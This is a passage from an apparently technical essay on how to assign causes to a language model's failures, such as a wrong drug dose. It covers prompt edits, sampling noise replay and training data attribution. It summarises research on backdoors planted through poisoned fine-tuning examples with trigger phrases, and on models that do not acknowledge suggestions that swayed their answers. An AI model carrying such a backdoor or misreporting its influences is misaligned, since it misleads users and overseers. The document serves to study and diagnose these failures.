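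This is a serious result for anyone who hopes to identify causes by reading activations, but it doesn't cover interventions. The researchers excluded these, including activation patching, because they would come close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict.

### When any edit would have changed the answer

Changing a prompt's content always changes its wording too. If the assistant refuses after an engineer deletes "I'm a nurse", it might be because the claim is missing, or because this assistant's answers change with any edit to the prompt.

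Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* that whether a model appears gender-biased can depend on the comparison. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 percent of them. When they instead paraphrased a sentence and kept its meaning, the model changed its answer in 14.1 percent, a statistically indistinguishable figure.

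Their remedy is to compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens. Let p be the original prompt, p′ the prompt with the targeted edit and p″ the paraphrase. For each prompt they compute

Δ = d(p, p′) − d(p, p″)

where d measures how far apart the model's answer probabilities are under the two prompts. An edit shows an effect of its content only if the average Δ is reliably above zero. Using probabilities catches changes that a count of altered answers would miss, such as a fall from 95 to 85 percent in the probability of "yes". Matching the length of the edit matters too. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, a small model changed its answer for 6 percent of patients when paraphrases altered 5 percent of the tokens, and for 14 percent when they altered 60 percent.

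Yang and colleagues applied this comparison with paraphrases to an earlier benchmark that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant after correction for the number of tests, and all five involved adding colourful language to prompts for the smaller of two models. Comparing each edit only with repeated runs of the unchanged prompt would not have been enough. That comparison showed an effect in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but 12 of the 14 effects disappeared when the edits were compared with paraphrases.

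The method can still find real effects. When the researchers swapped the gender terms and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model changed its answer 87 percent of the time. In a test with biographies, changing the subject to a woman reliably lowered the odds of a model answering "professor" rather than "nurse", although it rarely changed the final answer.

A null result here is weaker than it may look. The medical samples were small, and paraphrases that accidentally alter the meaning make an effect of gender harder to detect. The test also averages over many prompts, so it is evidence about a general claim, but swapping the gender could still be what changed one particular patient's diagnosis. To check, an engineer could make many versions of the swap and many paraphrases of the same prompt. If nearly all the swaps change the diagnosis and almost no paraphrases do, gender is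 the better explanation. The randomNum case passes a rough version of this test, because replacing the parameter names with "upper" and "lower" is an edit of the same kind and the model still made the mistake.

The same precaution applies to the reasons models give for their own choices. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) describes a test in which a model picks one of several candidates and says what a rejected candidate's profile lacked. The researcher adds the missing fact to that profile and asks again. For comparison, she adds an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile, or adds the fact to a profile the model never mentioned. In the study's worked example, the choice changed only when she added the missing fact to the profile the model had said lacked it.

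### Training a model to name what influenced it

Most users see one response and never rerun the model. It would help them if the assistant could say, "I would not have given this dose without the search result." *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this and then trained some to do it better.

They gave the model trivia questions, each with a suggested answer, and had it end its response by naming any supplied information it relied on. To check this, they removed the suggestion and asked the question four more times. The suggestion counts as influential if the model's original answer matched it and at most one of the four new answers did. It counts as non-influential if the original answer did not match it or if at least three of the new answers did. This is close to the but-for test but narrower, because it doesn't count a suggestion as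 influential when it pushes the model towards an answer that is neither the suggested one nor the one it would otherwise have given.

| Model | Names the suggestion when it was influential | Names it when it was not | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
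| Qwen3-8B after training | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions, so a model that always or never names the suggestion scores 0.5. None of the eleven commercial models scored above 0.66. The training, called CREDIT, uses the model's own responses, with only the closing statement rewritten to agree with the removal test. Zhou and colleagues also tried training Qwen3-8B to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning. Its reasoning then scored 0.74 on a smaller set of questions, but the statement shown to the user stayed at 0.50.

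The training carried over only partly to kinds of information it had not covered, and it failed for notes in the system prompt. When such a note simply supplied an answer, the trained Qwen model almost always followed it, but mentioned the note in only 2 percent of the cases where the note influenced its answer. In the dangerous dose example, a user would therefore be unlikely to learn about the company's ban on disclaimers this way.

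These statements are also not evidence that the model can observe its own workings. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict the effects of prompt edits, each on data about itself and on data about the other. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. A statement that a model has been trained to make is more like a prediction based on many similar cases.

Rerunning the model remains the standard way to check influence, and it takes little compute when there is only one suggestion to test. A single extra answer generated without the suggestion reproduces the labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although this figure is optimistic because that answer was one of the four used to assign the label. The compute required grows with the number of inputs, and much faster when inputs matter only jointly. For example, if the user and a web search both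 suggest the same wrong dose, and either would have been enough, removing just one doesn't change the answer. The removal test therefore labels both non-influential, and a model trained on these labels would learn to generate reports that it relied on neither.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that finding joint causes would require rerunning the model with combinations of inputs removed. With ten inputs and four answers per test, removing inputs one at a time takes 40 extra answers, while removing every combination takes 4,092. In their own experiments with several inputs, they avoided the problem by making the inputs disagree. Some inputs are also hard to remove. For example, deleting an early search result from an agent's run may leave later steps referring to something that no longer exists.

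### What a prompt edit leaves open

An edit that passes these checks shows that the answer depended on part of the input. If the assistant refuses whenever the user's claim to be a nurse is removed, and still answers when the claim is paraphrased, the claim is a but-for cause of the assistant's answering rather than refusing. When responses are sampled randomly, the test shows only that the claim changes how often the assistant refuses, so it takes further argument to conclude that the claim caused a particular response.

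More edits to the prompt can narrow down which aspect of the claim mattered. If "my sister is a nurse" also prevents the refusal, the assistant may be responding to the word "nurse" rather than to the user's profession. But prompt edits alone can't show which internal components produced the effect, since two networks can give the same output for every prompt while computing it differently.

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, trace how one prompt edit affects the network internally. They gave two small open models stories about moral conflicts and asked whether the storyteller was in the wrong. Some prompts also suggested that the storyteller was. The suggestion lowered one model's accuracy from 72.3 to 62.5 percent and the other's from 76.2 to 72.6 percent. Yet a search of 500 responses from each model found only 113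 and 4, respectively, that openly acknowledged the suggestion.

To locate the effect, the researchers ran the network on a finished response under both prompts and compared the probabilities for each next token. In HP terms, the words already written are the contingency. The researchers then trained a small module to change the activations under one prompt until the output resembled what the other prompt would produce, and noted where those changes mattered most.

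Many of these places were line breaks, indentation, punctuation and the words of the question itself, and fewer were words that carried the argument. In one of the models, the module reproduced only about 48 percent of the difference between the two prompts, so Im and colleagues checked its results by activation patching in the original network. They conclude that these tokens carry a substantial part of the suggestion's influence and can change both the wording of the reasoning and the verdict. Someone who read the reasoning for signs of the suggestion would have missed this influence.

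### Can the investigator pick a convenient foil?

After the assistant gave the dangerous dose, the company could ask why it answered rather than refused, and cite the user's claim to be a nurse. The user could ask why it gave the wrong dose rather than the correct one, and cite the model. Both answers would be true, so investigators who may choose the foil can apparently choose the cause as well.

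The company can choose which true answer to publish, but that choice doesn't change the true answer to a given question. Once the company has named refusal as its foil, anyone with access to the assistant can delete the user's claim and see whether the assistant refuses. Leaving the foil unstated is misleading because "the user's claim caused the incident" sounds like a complete account, while "the user's claim is why the assistant answered instead of refusing" plainly leaves the wrong figure unexplained.

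Some foils are also better justified than others. A foil can be based on what the assistant usually does with similar prompts, or on what the developer has publicly said it should do. If the developer's rules tell the assistant to answer nurses, refusal was the wrong foil, and the company's question doesn't address the actual fault. Contrasts alone don't settle which of the remaining causes deserves the blame.

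An investigator might also change the foil after seeing which edits work. CHIVE prevents this by fixing its yes-or-no question before the experiments begin, but that question can cover several foils. In the randomNum case, a response counted as free of the mistake if it either gave the correct range or didn't mention the range. If the question is whether the assistant states a dangerous dose, an edit that makes it refuse looks as successful as one that makes it give the correct dose. Engineers could avoid this by fixing separate questions in advance for refusal, the correct dose and the warning. They could use the same responses to answer all three, without running the assistant again.

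## Was the random choice of tokens a cause?

Suppose an assistant tells a user to take 50 milligrams of a drug when the safe dose is 5. An engineer sends the model the same prompt five more times and gets the correct dose every time. The prompt and the weights haven't changed, so apart from small rounding effects in the hardware, the difference must come from the random draws that select each token.

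Five correct reruns do not show that the failure was rare. If the model gives the wrong dose with probability 0.3, five reruns will all be correct 17 percent of the time. Even ten correct reruns rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much chance affects refusals. He sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using four temperatures and five random seeds at each. (A seed is the number from which software generates random-looking numbers.) Another model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. At a temperature of 1, the label changed between seeds for 13 to 24 percent of requests, depending on the model. At a temperature of 0, it changed for 5 to 12 percent, even though the software then always picks the most likely token. Larsen attributes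 those changes to rounding in the hardware and to labelling errors, so a failure can disappear on a rerun for reasons other than the random choice of tokens.

A causal model can include the random draw of tokens as a variable. If a different draw would have produced the correct dose, the draw is a but-for cause of the wrong one, like the harmful opening in the earlier four-factor example. Judging the other candidate causes is harder. Whether the prompt caused the wrong dose depends on what the assistant would have said given a different prompt, and it is unclear whether that comparison should keep the same random draw or use a new one. Theories of actual causation offer little guidance, because most of them assume a deterministic world, as *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) points out.

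### Replaying the same noise

Two research teams independently proposed keeping the luck fixed: Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*. Both treat sampling as a fixed rule applied to hidden noise. At each step, the software draws a separate random number U(t) for every token t in the vocabulary, using a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. It then selects the token with the highest total:

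selected token = the t with the largest value of log p(t) + U(t)

Here p(t) is the probability that the network gives to token t. With Gumbel noise, each token is chosen with probability p(t), so the model behaves as it would with any other correct sampling method. But the formula separates the network's contribution, p(t), from luck, U(t). A researcher can find out what the model would have produced under another prompt by recalculating p(t) and keeping every U(t) the same.

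Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each step, which lets them recreate the exact noise later. Ravfogel and colleagues can start from a finished text whose noise nobody saved. For each token in the text, they draw a plausible total of score plus noise, then a lower total for every other token the network could have chosen. Subtracting the network's scores from these totals leaves the noise. Many sets of noise could have produced the same text, so this method gives probabilities for different alternative answers, while saved noise gives a single answer.

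Ravfogel and colleagues used replay to study changes to a model's weights. They edited GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then replayed the noise from 75 sentences that had placed the museum in Paris. The edited model put it in Rome in 54.6 percent of the replays and in Paris in the rest. Other parts of the sentences also changed, and the researchers could attribute these side effects to the edit because the noise was the same. Two ordinary runs would have differed even without the edit.

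Long answers generated with the same noise can still diverge, because the same noise can select different tokens once the probabilities differ. In one of Chatzi and colleagues' examples, a model wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and ends up alone and full of regret. They changed her name to Maeve and replayed the noise. The new story matched the old one for several sentences, then diverged and ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love.

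### Running the model again

Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that the altered prompt should get new luck. He uses a kind of causal model that he had introduced in *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2024), in which a variable's causes need not determine its value. In a language model, the prompt and the earlier tokens determine only the probabilities for the next token. Beckers proves that if the actual prompt was x, the actual answer was y, and x* is any other prompt, then

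P(the answer would have been y* if the prompt had been x*, given x and y) = P(y* | x*)

The right-hand side is the ordinary probability of getting y* from the prompt x*, so a fresh run with the altered prompt shows what might have happened. The proof relies on every token in the answer depending on the whole prompt. Once the prompt is different, the model draws every token under conditions that never occurred in the actual conversation, so the actual answer carries no information about those draws. If the prompt stays the same, the actual answer stands. Sending the same prompt again starts a new conversation and doesn't show how the old one could have gone differently.

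Beckers prefers this account for several reasons. Computers produce their "random" numbers by a deterministic procedure, which might start from the time of day. If we took that procedure literally, what the assistant would have said to another prompt could depend on when it was run. Theorists who study programs with randomness usually ignore such details and treat the probabilities as basic. The Gumbel method doesn't describe how tokens are actually sampled either, unless the operator uses it.

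He also objects that the method is built to favor unchanged answers, a property known as counterfactual stability. A new token can replace the actual one only if the altered prompt multiplies the new token's probability by a larger factor than the actual token's. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, with every number equally likely, and picks 1. Under a different prompt, every number is again equally likely. Stability implies that the model would certainly still have picked 1, while a fresh run would pick 1 with a probability of one in 1,000. This preference is also unhelpful to someone looking for small edits that would have changed the answer a great deal.

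A fresh run also requires no access to the sampling software, so anyone who can send prompts to a closed commercial model can do one.

### A two-token example

The accounts can disagree considerably about a single token. Suppose the next token in the assistant's answer must be either "50" or "5". Under the actual prompt, "50" had a probability of 0.3, and the software drew it. The engineer finds a system prompt line telling the assistant to answer without checking its figures. Without that line, the probability of "50" would have been 0.1. Would deleting the line have prevented the wrong dose?

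On Beckers's account, if the line had been deleted, the assistant would have drawn a new token, which would have been "50" with probability 0.1. Deleting the line would therefore have prevented the wrong dose with probability 0.9.

To replay the noise, we can combine the two Gumbel numbers into one number R, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The software selects "50" whenever R is below the probability of "50". Since it selected "50", R must have been below 0.3. Without the line, it would have selected "50" only if R was below 0.1. The assistant would therefore still have given the wrong dose with a probability of 0.1 / 0.3 = 1/3, so deleting the line would have prevented the error with a probability of about 0.67.

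The same reasoning gives the results for other edits:

| Change to the prompt | Probability of "50" | Chance that the change prevents the wrong dose: fresh run | Chance that the change prevents the wrong dose: replayed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding a comma that has no effect on the probabilities | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Deleting the line | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Adding a line that makes errors more likely | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

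The comma is the best argument for replaying the noise. It has no effect on the network's probabilities, yet on the fresh-run account the user would probably have received the correct dose if the prompt had contained it, because the assistant would have drawn again. That is defensible as a statement about chance, but it is useless for identifying what caused the wrong dose, because any change to the prompt would get credit for the new draw.

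An engineer who uses fresh runs can correct for this by subtracting the result for a meaningless edit, much as Yang and colleagues compared their edits with paraphrases. Here that gives 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, which is the fall in the probability of the wrong dose from 0.3 to 0.1. Replay gives that fall divided by the original 0.3, or 0.67. The 0.2 is how much the line added to the risk in any conversation of this kind, while the 0.67 is the chance that the line made the difference in a conversation that has already gone wrong.

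### How much depends on the sampling method

The figure of 0.67 depends on the sampling method. Another method could select "50" when R is below 0.3 under the original prompt and when R is above 0.9 under the altered one. The output probabilities under each prompt would stay the same, but every draw that produced "50" in the original conversation would produce "5" in the replay, so deleting the line would certainly have prevented the error. Across all possible sampling methods, the chance that the wrong dose would have occurred anyway ranges from 0 to 1/3. More ordinary runs cannot narrow that range, because each prompt's output probabilities are the same under all these methods.

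Counterfactual stability rules out such contrived methods. With only two tokens, 1/3 is the only answer it allows, but with more tokens it can allow several. In an example from Beckers, the actual prompt gives three tokens probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the model draws the second. The altered prompt gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0 and 0.6. A fresh run on the altered prompt yields the first token with probability 0.4, while Gumbel replay yields it with probability 0.35. Both results satisfy stability, so stability can't be the reason for choosing 0.35.

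Ravfogel and colleagues offer a different defence, based on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of choice. In that model, each option has a fixed score plus its own independent noise, and the option with the highest total is chosen. If a language model samples this way from more than two tokens, the noise must follow the Gumbel distribution to give the right probabilities. The researchers acknowledge that this is an appeal to precedent. Thurstone's model has long been used in research on human decisions, but a company can sample tokens in some other way.

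The dispute disappears if the company records its noise and replays it through the sampling method it actually used. In the two-token example, if the records show that R was 0.05, the assistant would have given the wrong dose with or without the line. If R was 0.2, deleting the line would have prevented the error. In either case, the investigator knows what the machine would have done and gains nothing from a fresh run. Without records, the Gumbel figure depends on a convention, and the fresh-run figure is safer if the investigator also reports the baseline for a meaningless edit. Beckers considers the two methods suitable for different purposes and shows how to add stability to his own framework without hidden noise.

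Replay also saves computation. An engineer can estimate how much the line raises the error rate by comparing pairs of runs, one with the line and one without. If the two runs in each pair share their noise, less of the difference between them is due to luck. In the two-token example, the variance of that difference falls from 0.30 to 0.16, so the engineer needs only about half as many pairs for the same precision. This saving doesn't depend on whether replay reveals what would have happened.

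### Causes that raise the probability

Neither account yet gives a test for when the prompt counts as an actual cause. If the but-for test requires that the outcome would certainly have been different, the line fails, because deleting it doesn't guarantee the correct dose. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers requires only that the outcome might have been different. That test is too easy for a language model's prompt to pass. The standard formula gives every token some probability, so the assistant might have said "5" after almost any edit. Both the comma and the added line that makes errors more likely would therefore pass the test.

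The philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn instead extended the HP definition to probabilities. Maldonado, Krumme and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Pouring*, state his condition as follows. Take a path of influence from X to the outcome Y. Let W stand for the variables off the path and Z for those along it, with w* and z* as their actual values. Then X = x rather than x′ is an actual cause of Y if, for every subset Z′ of Z,

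P(Y | do(W = w*, X = x, Z′ = z*)) > P(Y | do(W = w*, X = x′))

where "do" marks variables that someone sets by intervention. Roughly, the actual value of X must make the outcome more likely than the alternative would have, and this must remain true when we hold any of the intermediate steps at their actual values.

The two-token example has no intermediate steps. The line in the system prompt is a cause of the wrong dose because it raises the probability of that dose from 0.1 to 0.3. The absence of the comma is not a cause, because the probability is 0.3 with or without the comma.

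Intermediate steps matter when a failure did not happen in the usual way. Suppose an unusual prompt makes a model more likely to open its answer with "Sure", and dangerous instructions usually follow that opening. In one conversation the model opens with a refusal but gives the instructions anyway. The prompt affects the instructions only through the opening, and after a refusal their probability is 0.02. With an ordinary prompt and the opening left to chance, the probability would have been 0.1. Since 0.02 is less than 0.1, the condition fails, and the unusual prompt did not cause the instructions in this conversation, even though it makes them more likely in general.

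Maldonado and colleagues applied the definition to a simulated robot that pours the contents of one container into another, and they knew of no earlier practical use of it. They learned a causal graph from simulated trials and trained neural networks to estimate the probabilities. When the robot spilled something, they tested whether a particular feature, such as the width of the target container, was an actual cause. They then looked for the nearest value of that feature that would bring the probability of a spill below a chosen limit. An engineer could treat the lines of a system prompt in the same way, estimating the probabilities by running the model instead of training more networks.

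The definition does not remove the uncertainty about a single case. By the replay calculation, a third of the users who received the wrong dose would have received it even without the line, but under the definition, the line is a cause for all of them.

### Why in this conversation, and why at all

On the replay account, the noise is a separate event that helps produce the token, and different noise would have produced "5". On Beckers's account, the token has a probability but no separate event produces it, so drawing "50" is the same event as "50" appearing. On both accounts, the token can cause what follows. If the engineer replaces "50" with "5" halfway through the answer and lets the model continue, any change in the rest of the answer is an effect of changing that token.

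The draw explains why this user received the wrong dose when others with the same prompt did not, but not why such errors happen at all. Suppose each conversation has a 0.001 chance of a dangerous error and the assistant holds 1,000 conversations a day. The chance of at least one error that day is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If the software had redrawn all of that day's tokens, the chance of an error would still have been 63 percent, though the error would probably have affected a different user. If the developer had reduced the error rate per conversation to 0.0001, the chance of an error that day would have been under 10 percent.

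But-for reasoning can obscure this. If exactly one error occurred that day, the draw behind it is a but-for cause of there having been any error. If two occurred, neither draw alone is, because the other error would still have happened. The number of errors on one day is a matter of luck, so it is a poor guide to what the developer should change.

Repeated attempts by a single user have the same effect. Someone who resends a prompt that succeeds 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The draw determines which attempt succeeds, but the user's persistence and the model's 30 percent rate make success likely.

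### The temperature setting

A person chooses the temperature, though not the random draw. In the two-token example, "50" has a probability of 0.3 at a temperature of 1. The standard formula lowers this to 0.16 at a temperature of 0.5, and at 0 the software always selects "5". The temperature setting is therefore a but-for cause of the wrong dose in the ordinary sense. Fresh runs and replayed noise give the same result at a temperature of 0, because the software makes no random draw. The engineer can check a whole answer with one run at that setting, subject to the rounding effects that Larsen observed.

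Lowering the temperature is not always safer. If "50" had a probability of 0.6 at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 0 would make the error certain. Compared with 0, the temperature of 1 would then not have been a cause of the error, and lowering it to 0 would have turned an error that some users with that prompt saw into one that all of them saw. In Larsen's experiment, responses became less consistent as the temperature rose, yet the models complied with harmful requests least often at the highest temperature, 1. He suggests that their answers may simply have become less coherent.

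When an incident report blames "randomness", it can be referring to either the random draw of a token or the temperature setting. The draw was a single event that no one controlled, and whether it is ever reasonable to call chance the cause is a question about causal selection. The operator could have tested the temperature setting in advance on the prompts that mattered.

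## Can a training example be a cause of a deployed model's failure?

The random draw could produce "50" only because the network assigned that token a probability of 0.3, and training had set the weights that produced this probability. If the training data included documents that gave the dose as 50 milligrams, an engineer might suspect that one of them caused the dangerous answer.

To test the suspicion, the developer would retrain the model without the document, give it the same prompt and see whether the failure goes away. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) poses the slightly broader counterfactual question of how a prediction would change if someone altered or removed a particular example. A structural causal model can represent each document with a variable that is 1 if the document is in the training data and 0 if it is not. The documents and the random choices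 made during training determine the weights, and the weights, prompt and sampling together determine the answer. A document may be years and many steps away from the answer, which could be a reason not to call it "the cause", but the HP definition does not depend on distance.

Almost every document changes the weights a little and is therefore a but-for cause of their exact values. That doesn't make it a cause of the wrong dose, because slightly different weights would usually have given the same answer.

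### Retraining and its approximations

Removing one example and training again is called leave-one-out retraining. Testing all n examples takes n + 1 training runs, one on the full data and one for each example left out. Even one extra run is expensive for a large language model, so researchers usually estimate the result instead. The field that develops these estimates is called training data attribution.

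Its best-known tool is the influence function, which comes from the statistics of the 1970s. Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. For a training example z and a test text q, the formula in Li, Le and colleagues (2026), *LoRIF*, amounts to

I(z, q) = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

The loss on a text measures how badly the model predicts it. The gradient g_z lists how fast the loss on z changes as each weight changes, and g_q does the same for q. The Hessian H is a table of second derivatives that describes how steeply the total training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

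We can derive the formula by considering a small change to the training data. At the trained weights, the total loss is at a minimum, so its gradient is zero. If z counts slightly more, by an amount ε, the weights move by Δθ to a new minimum, where HΔθ + εg_z ≈ 0. Therefore Δθ ≈ −εH⁻¹g_z, and the loss on q changes by about −ε × I(z, q). Removing z corresponds to ε = −1, so the predicted change is +I(z, q). If q is the dangerous answer, a positive score predicts that the answer would be less likely without z.

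A model with a single weight shows how good the approximation is. The weight θ is the dose the model outputs, and the loss on a document that gives the dose z is ½(θ − z)². If nine documents give 5 and one gives 50, training settles on the average, 9.5. Without the wrong document, it would settle on 5. The formula has g_z = 9.5 − 50 = −40.5 and H = 10, so it predicts that removing the document lowers θ by 4.05, to 5.45, which is 0.45 too high. In this model, the formula works well when the removed example is a small part of the data. With 999 correct documents and one wrong one, the error is less than 0.0001.

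Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) object in *Prototype Language Models* that most gradient-based methods assume that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, which does not hold for current language models. The full Hessian of a model with billions of weights would also have billions of rows and columns. Li, Le and colleagues compress the gradients and approximate the Hessian, which let them score 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion weights.

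They also compared their scores with actual retraining. They trained GPT-2 small on 1,024 passages and chose 50 of these at random for removal. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that each lacked a different one of the chosen passages, which made 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared starting weights and passage order, and removing a passage left its batch one short without shifting the later batches. This kept the randomness in training fixed, much as replaying the sampling noise does when comparing two prompts.

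The scores' ranking of the 50 passages correlated with the measured effects at 0.40 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement. A correlation of this size is useful for narrowing a search but too weak to establish that a particular document made the difference. The researchers also measured the change in loss on 487 test passages, and such a change may be far too small to alter an answer.

They averaged over seeds because training twice on the same data can yield different models, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. In *f-INE* (2025), one example received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when late. An average over seeds therefore describes what such training tends to produce in general. A deployed model comes from one run, and a document that usually makes no difference might have been decisive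 in that run. Checking this would require repeating the run with its original seed and data order.

### Why a single document rarely makes the difference

Suppose 250 training documents give the wrong dose and 100 would have been enough to teach the model that dose. Removing any one of them leaves 249, and the model still gives the wrong dose. No document is a cause by itself, just as no single vote is a cause of a landslide victory.

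To prevent the error, the developer has to remove 151 of the 250 documents, leaving 99. Removing 150 would leave 100, which is still enough to produce the error. Every set of 151 documents is therefore a minimal joint cause, and there are about 4 × 10⁷¹ such sets. Each document is part of a cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1/151.

A single document is more likely to be a cause of an error when no other document contains the same fact. If only one leaflet in the training data mentions a rare drug, and it misprints the dose as 50, then the leaflet is a but-for cause of the model's error unless the model would have guessed 50 anyway. But if 30 websites have copied the leaflet, removing the original may not prevent the error.

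Whether a document is a but-for cause can therefore depend on what strangers have published. If exactly 100 documents had given the wrong dose, each would have been a but-for cause. If a stranger had posted one more copy, all 101 would have been only parts of joint causes.

Choosing different variables can restore a single cause. If one person planted all 250 documents, a causal model can use one variable for whether the planting campaign took place. The campaign is then a but-for cause, because without it none of those documents would have existed. In a more detailed causal model with a variable for each document, each one still has only a small role.

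The sharp threshold of 100 is also a simplification. In practice, each document might raise the probability of "50" by a tiny amount, say from 0.2999 to 0.3. Under Fenton-Glynn's probabilistic definition, each of the 250 documents would then be a cause of the wrong dose, as would any other document that raised the probability. This is a weak sense of "cause", since removing one such document would lower the probability of the error by only 0.0001.

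### Removing groups of examples

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, removed a group of examples to eliminate a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a certain phrase appears. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions, 500 of which paired a wrong answer with a trigger phrase in a particular context. The model then gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9 percent of new questions that combined the phrase and the context.

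The researchers ranked all 5,000 examples with TracIn, which adds up each example's estimated effects at several saved stages of training. When they removed the top 500 and retrained, the rate of wrong answers fell to 5.3 percent. Removing the 500 poisoned examples instead gave 5.0 percent. The top 500 therefore satisfy AC2 for the high rate of wrong answers, but they are probably not a minimal cause, because removing fewer examples might have been enough.

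About 84 percent of the top-ranked examples that were removed were poisoned, so roughly 80 poisoned examples stayed in the training data, and these could not sustain the backdoor. Removing just one of the original 500 would almost certainly have made no visible difference. The number of poisoned examples the backdoor needs is still uncertain, because the remaining 80 were the ones TracIn had ranked lowest, and a random 80 might have had a stronger effect.

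Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) removed far fewer examples in *DATE-LM*. They fine-tuned three models on 5,473 short factual statements. For each of 20 answers, they had consistently falsified half of the statements, for example by replacing "Italy" with "Canada". One falsified statement placed the origin of an Italian cheese in Canada, and a fine-tuned model later generated the claim that Pietro Ferrero had died in Canada. The fine-tuning data didn't contain that claim. The model had generalized from other falsehoods.

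Next, the researchers collected the questions that a model had answered with the intended falsehood in all five attempts. For each of the 20 answers, they removed the ten statements that a given method ranked as most influential, then retrained the model. The largest model still gave the falsehood for 1 percent of the questions when they ranked statements by gradient similarity, and for 27 percent when they used a keyword search. Across all models and methods, the figure ranged from 1 to 33 percent.

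The removals may not explain all of these falls. Jiao and colleagues had selected questions that the original model always got wrong, and a second model trained on the same data would probably have answered some of them differently. They report no control in which they retrained the model without removing anything. Each answer also had about 60 falsified statements on average, so most of them were still in the data after the removals. The differences between methods are better evidence, because every method benefited from the same selection. However, the averages are over repeated answers, not repeated training runs.

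Retraining once for every group soon takes a lot of computation too. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) instead use unlearning, a short period of further training meant to bring a finished model close to one that never saw the group. They tested this on an image generator trained on ten classes of small pictures. For each of 2,048 generated pictures, they used both methods to find the class whose removal most reduced the model's estimated likelihood of producing that picture. Unlearning identified the same class as full retraining for 72.7 percent of the pictures and took two hours instead of 208.

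Agreement was only 45.6 percent in the test with 16 painting styles and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Even the retrained models in that test started from a network already trained on a huge collection of pictures, so they kept whatever it had learned about the styles. Neither test involved a language model.

Adding up the scores of single examples takes less computation but can be very inaccurate. On the ten classes, one such method agreed with retraining for 11.8 percent of the pictures, barely above chance, although another reached 71.6 percent in 35 hours. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) explain in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* that such sums ignore interactions between examples and can count near-duplicates repeatedly. For the 250 documents, adding up the effects of single removals instead gives too low a total. Removing any one document has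 no effect, so the sum is zero, yet removing all 250 eliminates the error.

### What each method estimates

Attribution methods often rank the same examples differently. Researchers commonly blame approximation error, but Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that the methods frequently estimate different quantities. A claim about influence has to specify the behavior, the change to the training data, and the process that turns that change into new weights.

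| Method | Change to the data | How the new weights arise |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | Remove the example | Train again |
| Influence functions | Count the example very slightly more | Find the new minimum near the trained weights |
| TracIn and similar methods | Count the example more | Add up its effects over the training run |
| Gradient similarity | Count the example more | Take one further training step |

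They tested this on a simple image classifier whose training loss has only one minimum, so they could compute the effects accurately. They compared rankings of the training examples on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Removing examples gave nearly the same ranking as counting them slightly more (0.98), but agreement fell to 0.77 for larger changes in the examples' weights. Measuring the score of the correct answer instead of the loss lowered agreement to 0.41. Taking one more training step gave a ranking almost unrelated to the one from moving to the new minimum (0.04).

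The choice of which behavior to measure also mattered for the backdoor. TracIn detected the poisoned examples with a score of 0.87 when the researchers measured the loss on the answer token, but only 0.48 when they averaged the loss over the whole response, most of which was an ordinary explanation. An engineer who wants to know which documents led the model to answer "50" is therefore better off measuring the loss on that token, because the loss on the whole response could lead her to documents from which the model learned how to write about drugs.

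### Removal or correction?

Retraining without a document shows what the model would have done if it had never seen the document. That comparison suits a page that the developer should never have collected. For a leaflet with a misprint, it makes more sense to ask what the model would have done if the leaflet had given the right dose. A model that had never seen the only leaflet on a rare drug might guess or refuse to answer, while a model trained on the corrected leaflet would probably output 5. Choosing between removal and correction is like choosing a foil.

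The choice between removing and correcting documents can also change the size of the joint causes. Suppose 250 documents give the wrong dose, 50, and 200 give the correct dose, 5, and the model outputs the wrong dose unless more documents contain the correct one. Preventing the error requires removing 51 documents but correcting only 26, because each correction subtracts one from the wrong side and adds one to the right side. AC2 accepts any alternative value the modeller has allowed, so the minimal joint causes have 26 members if those values include corrected versions.

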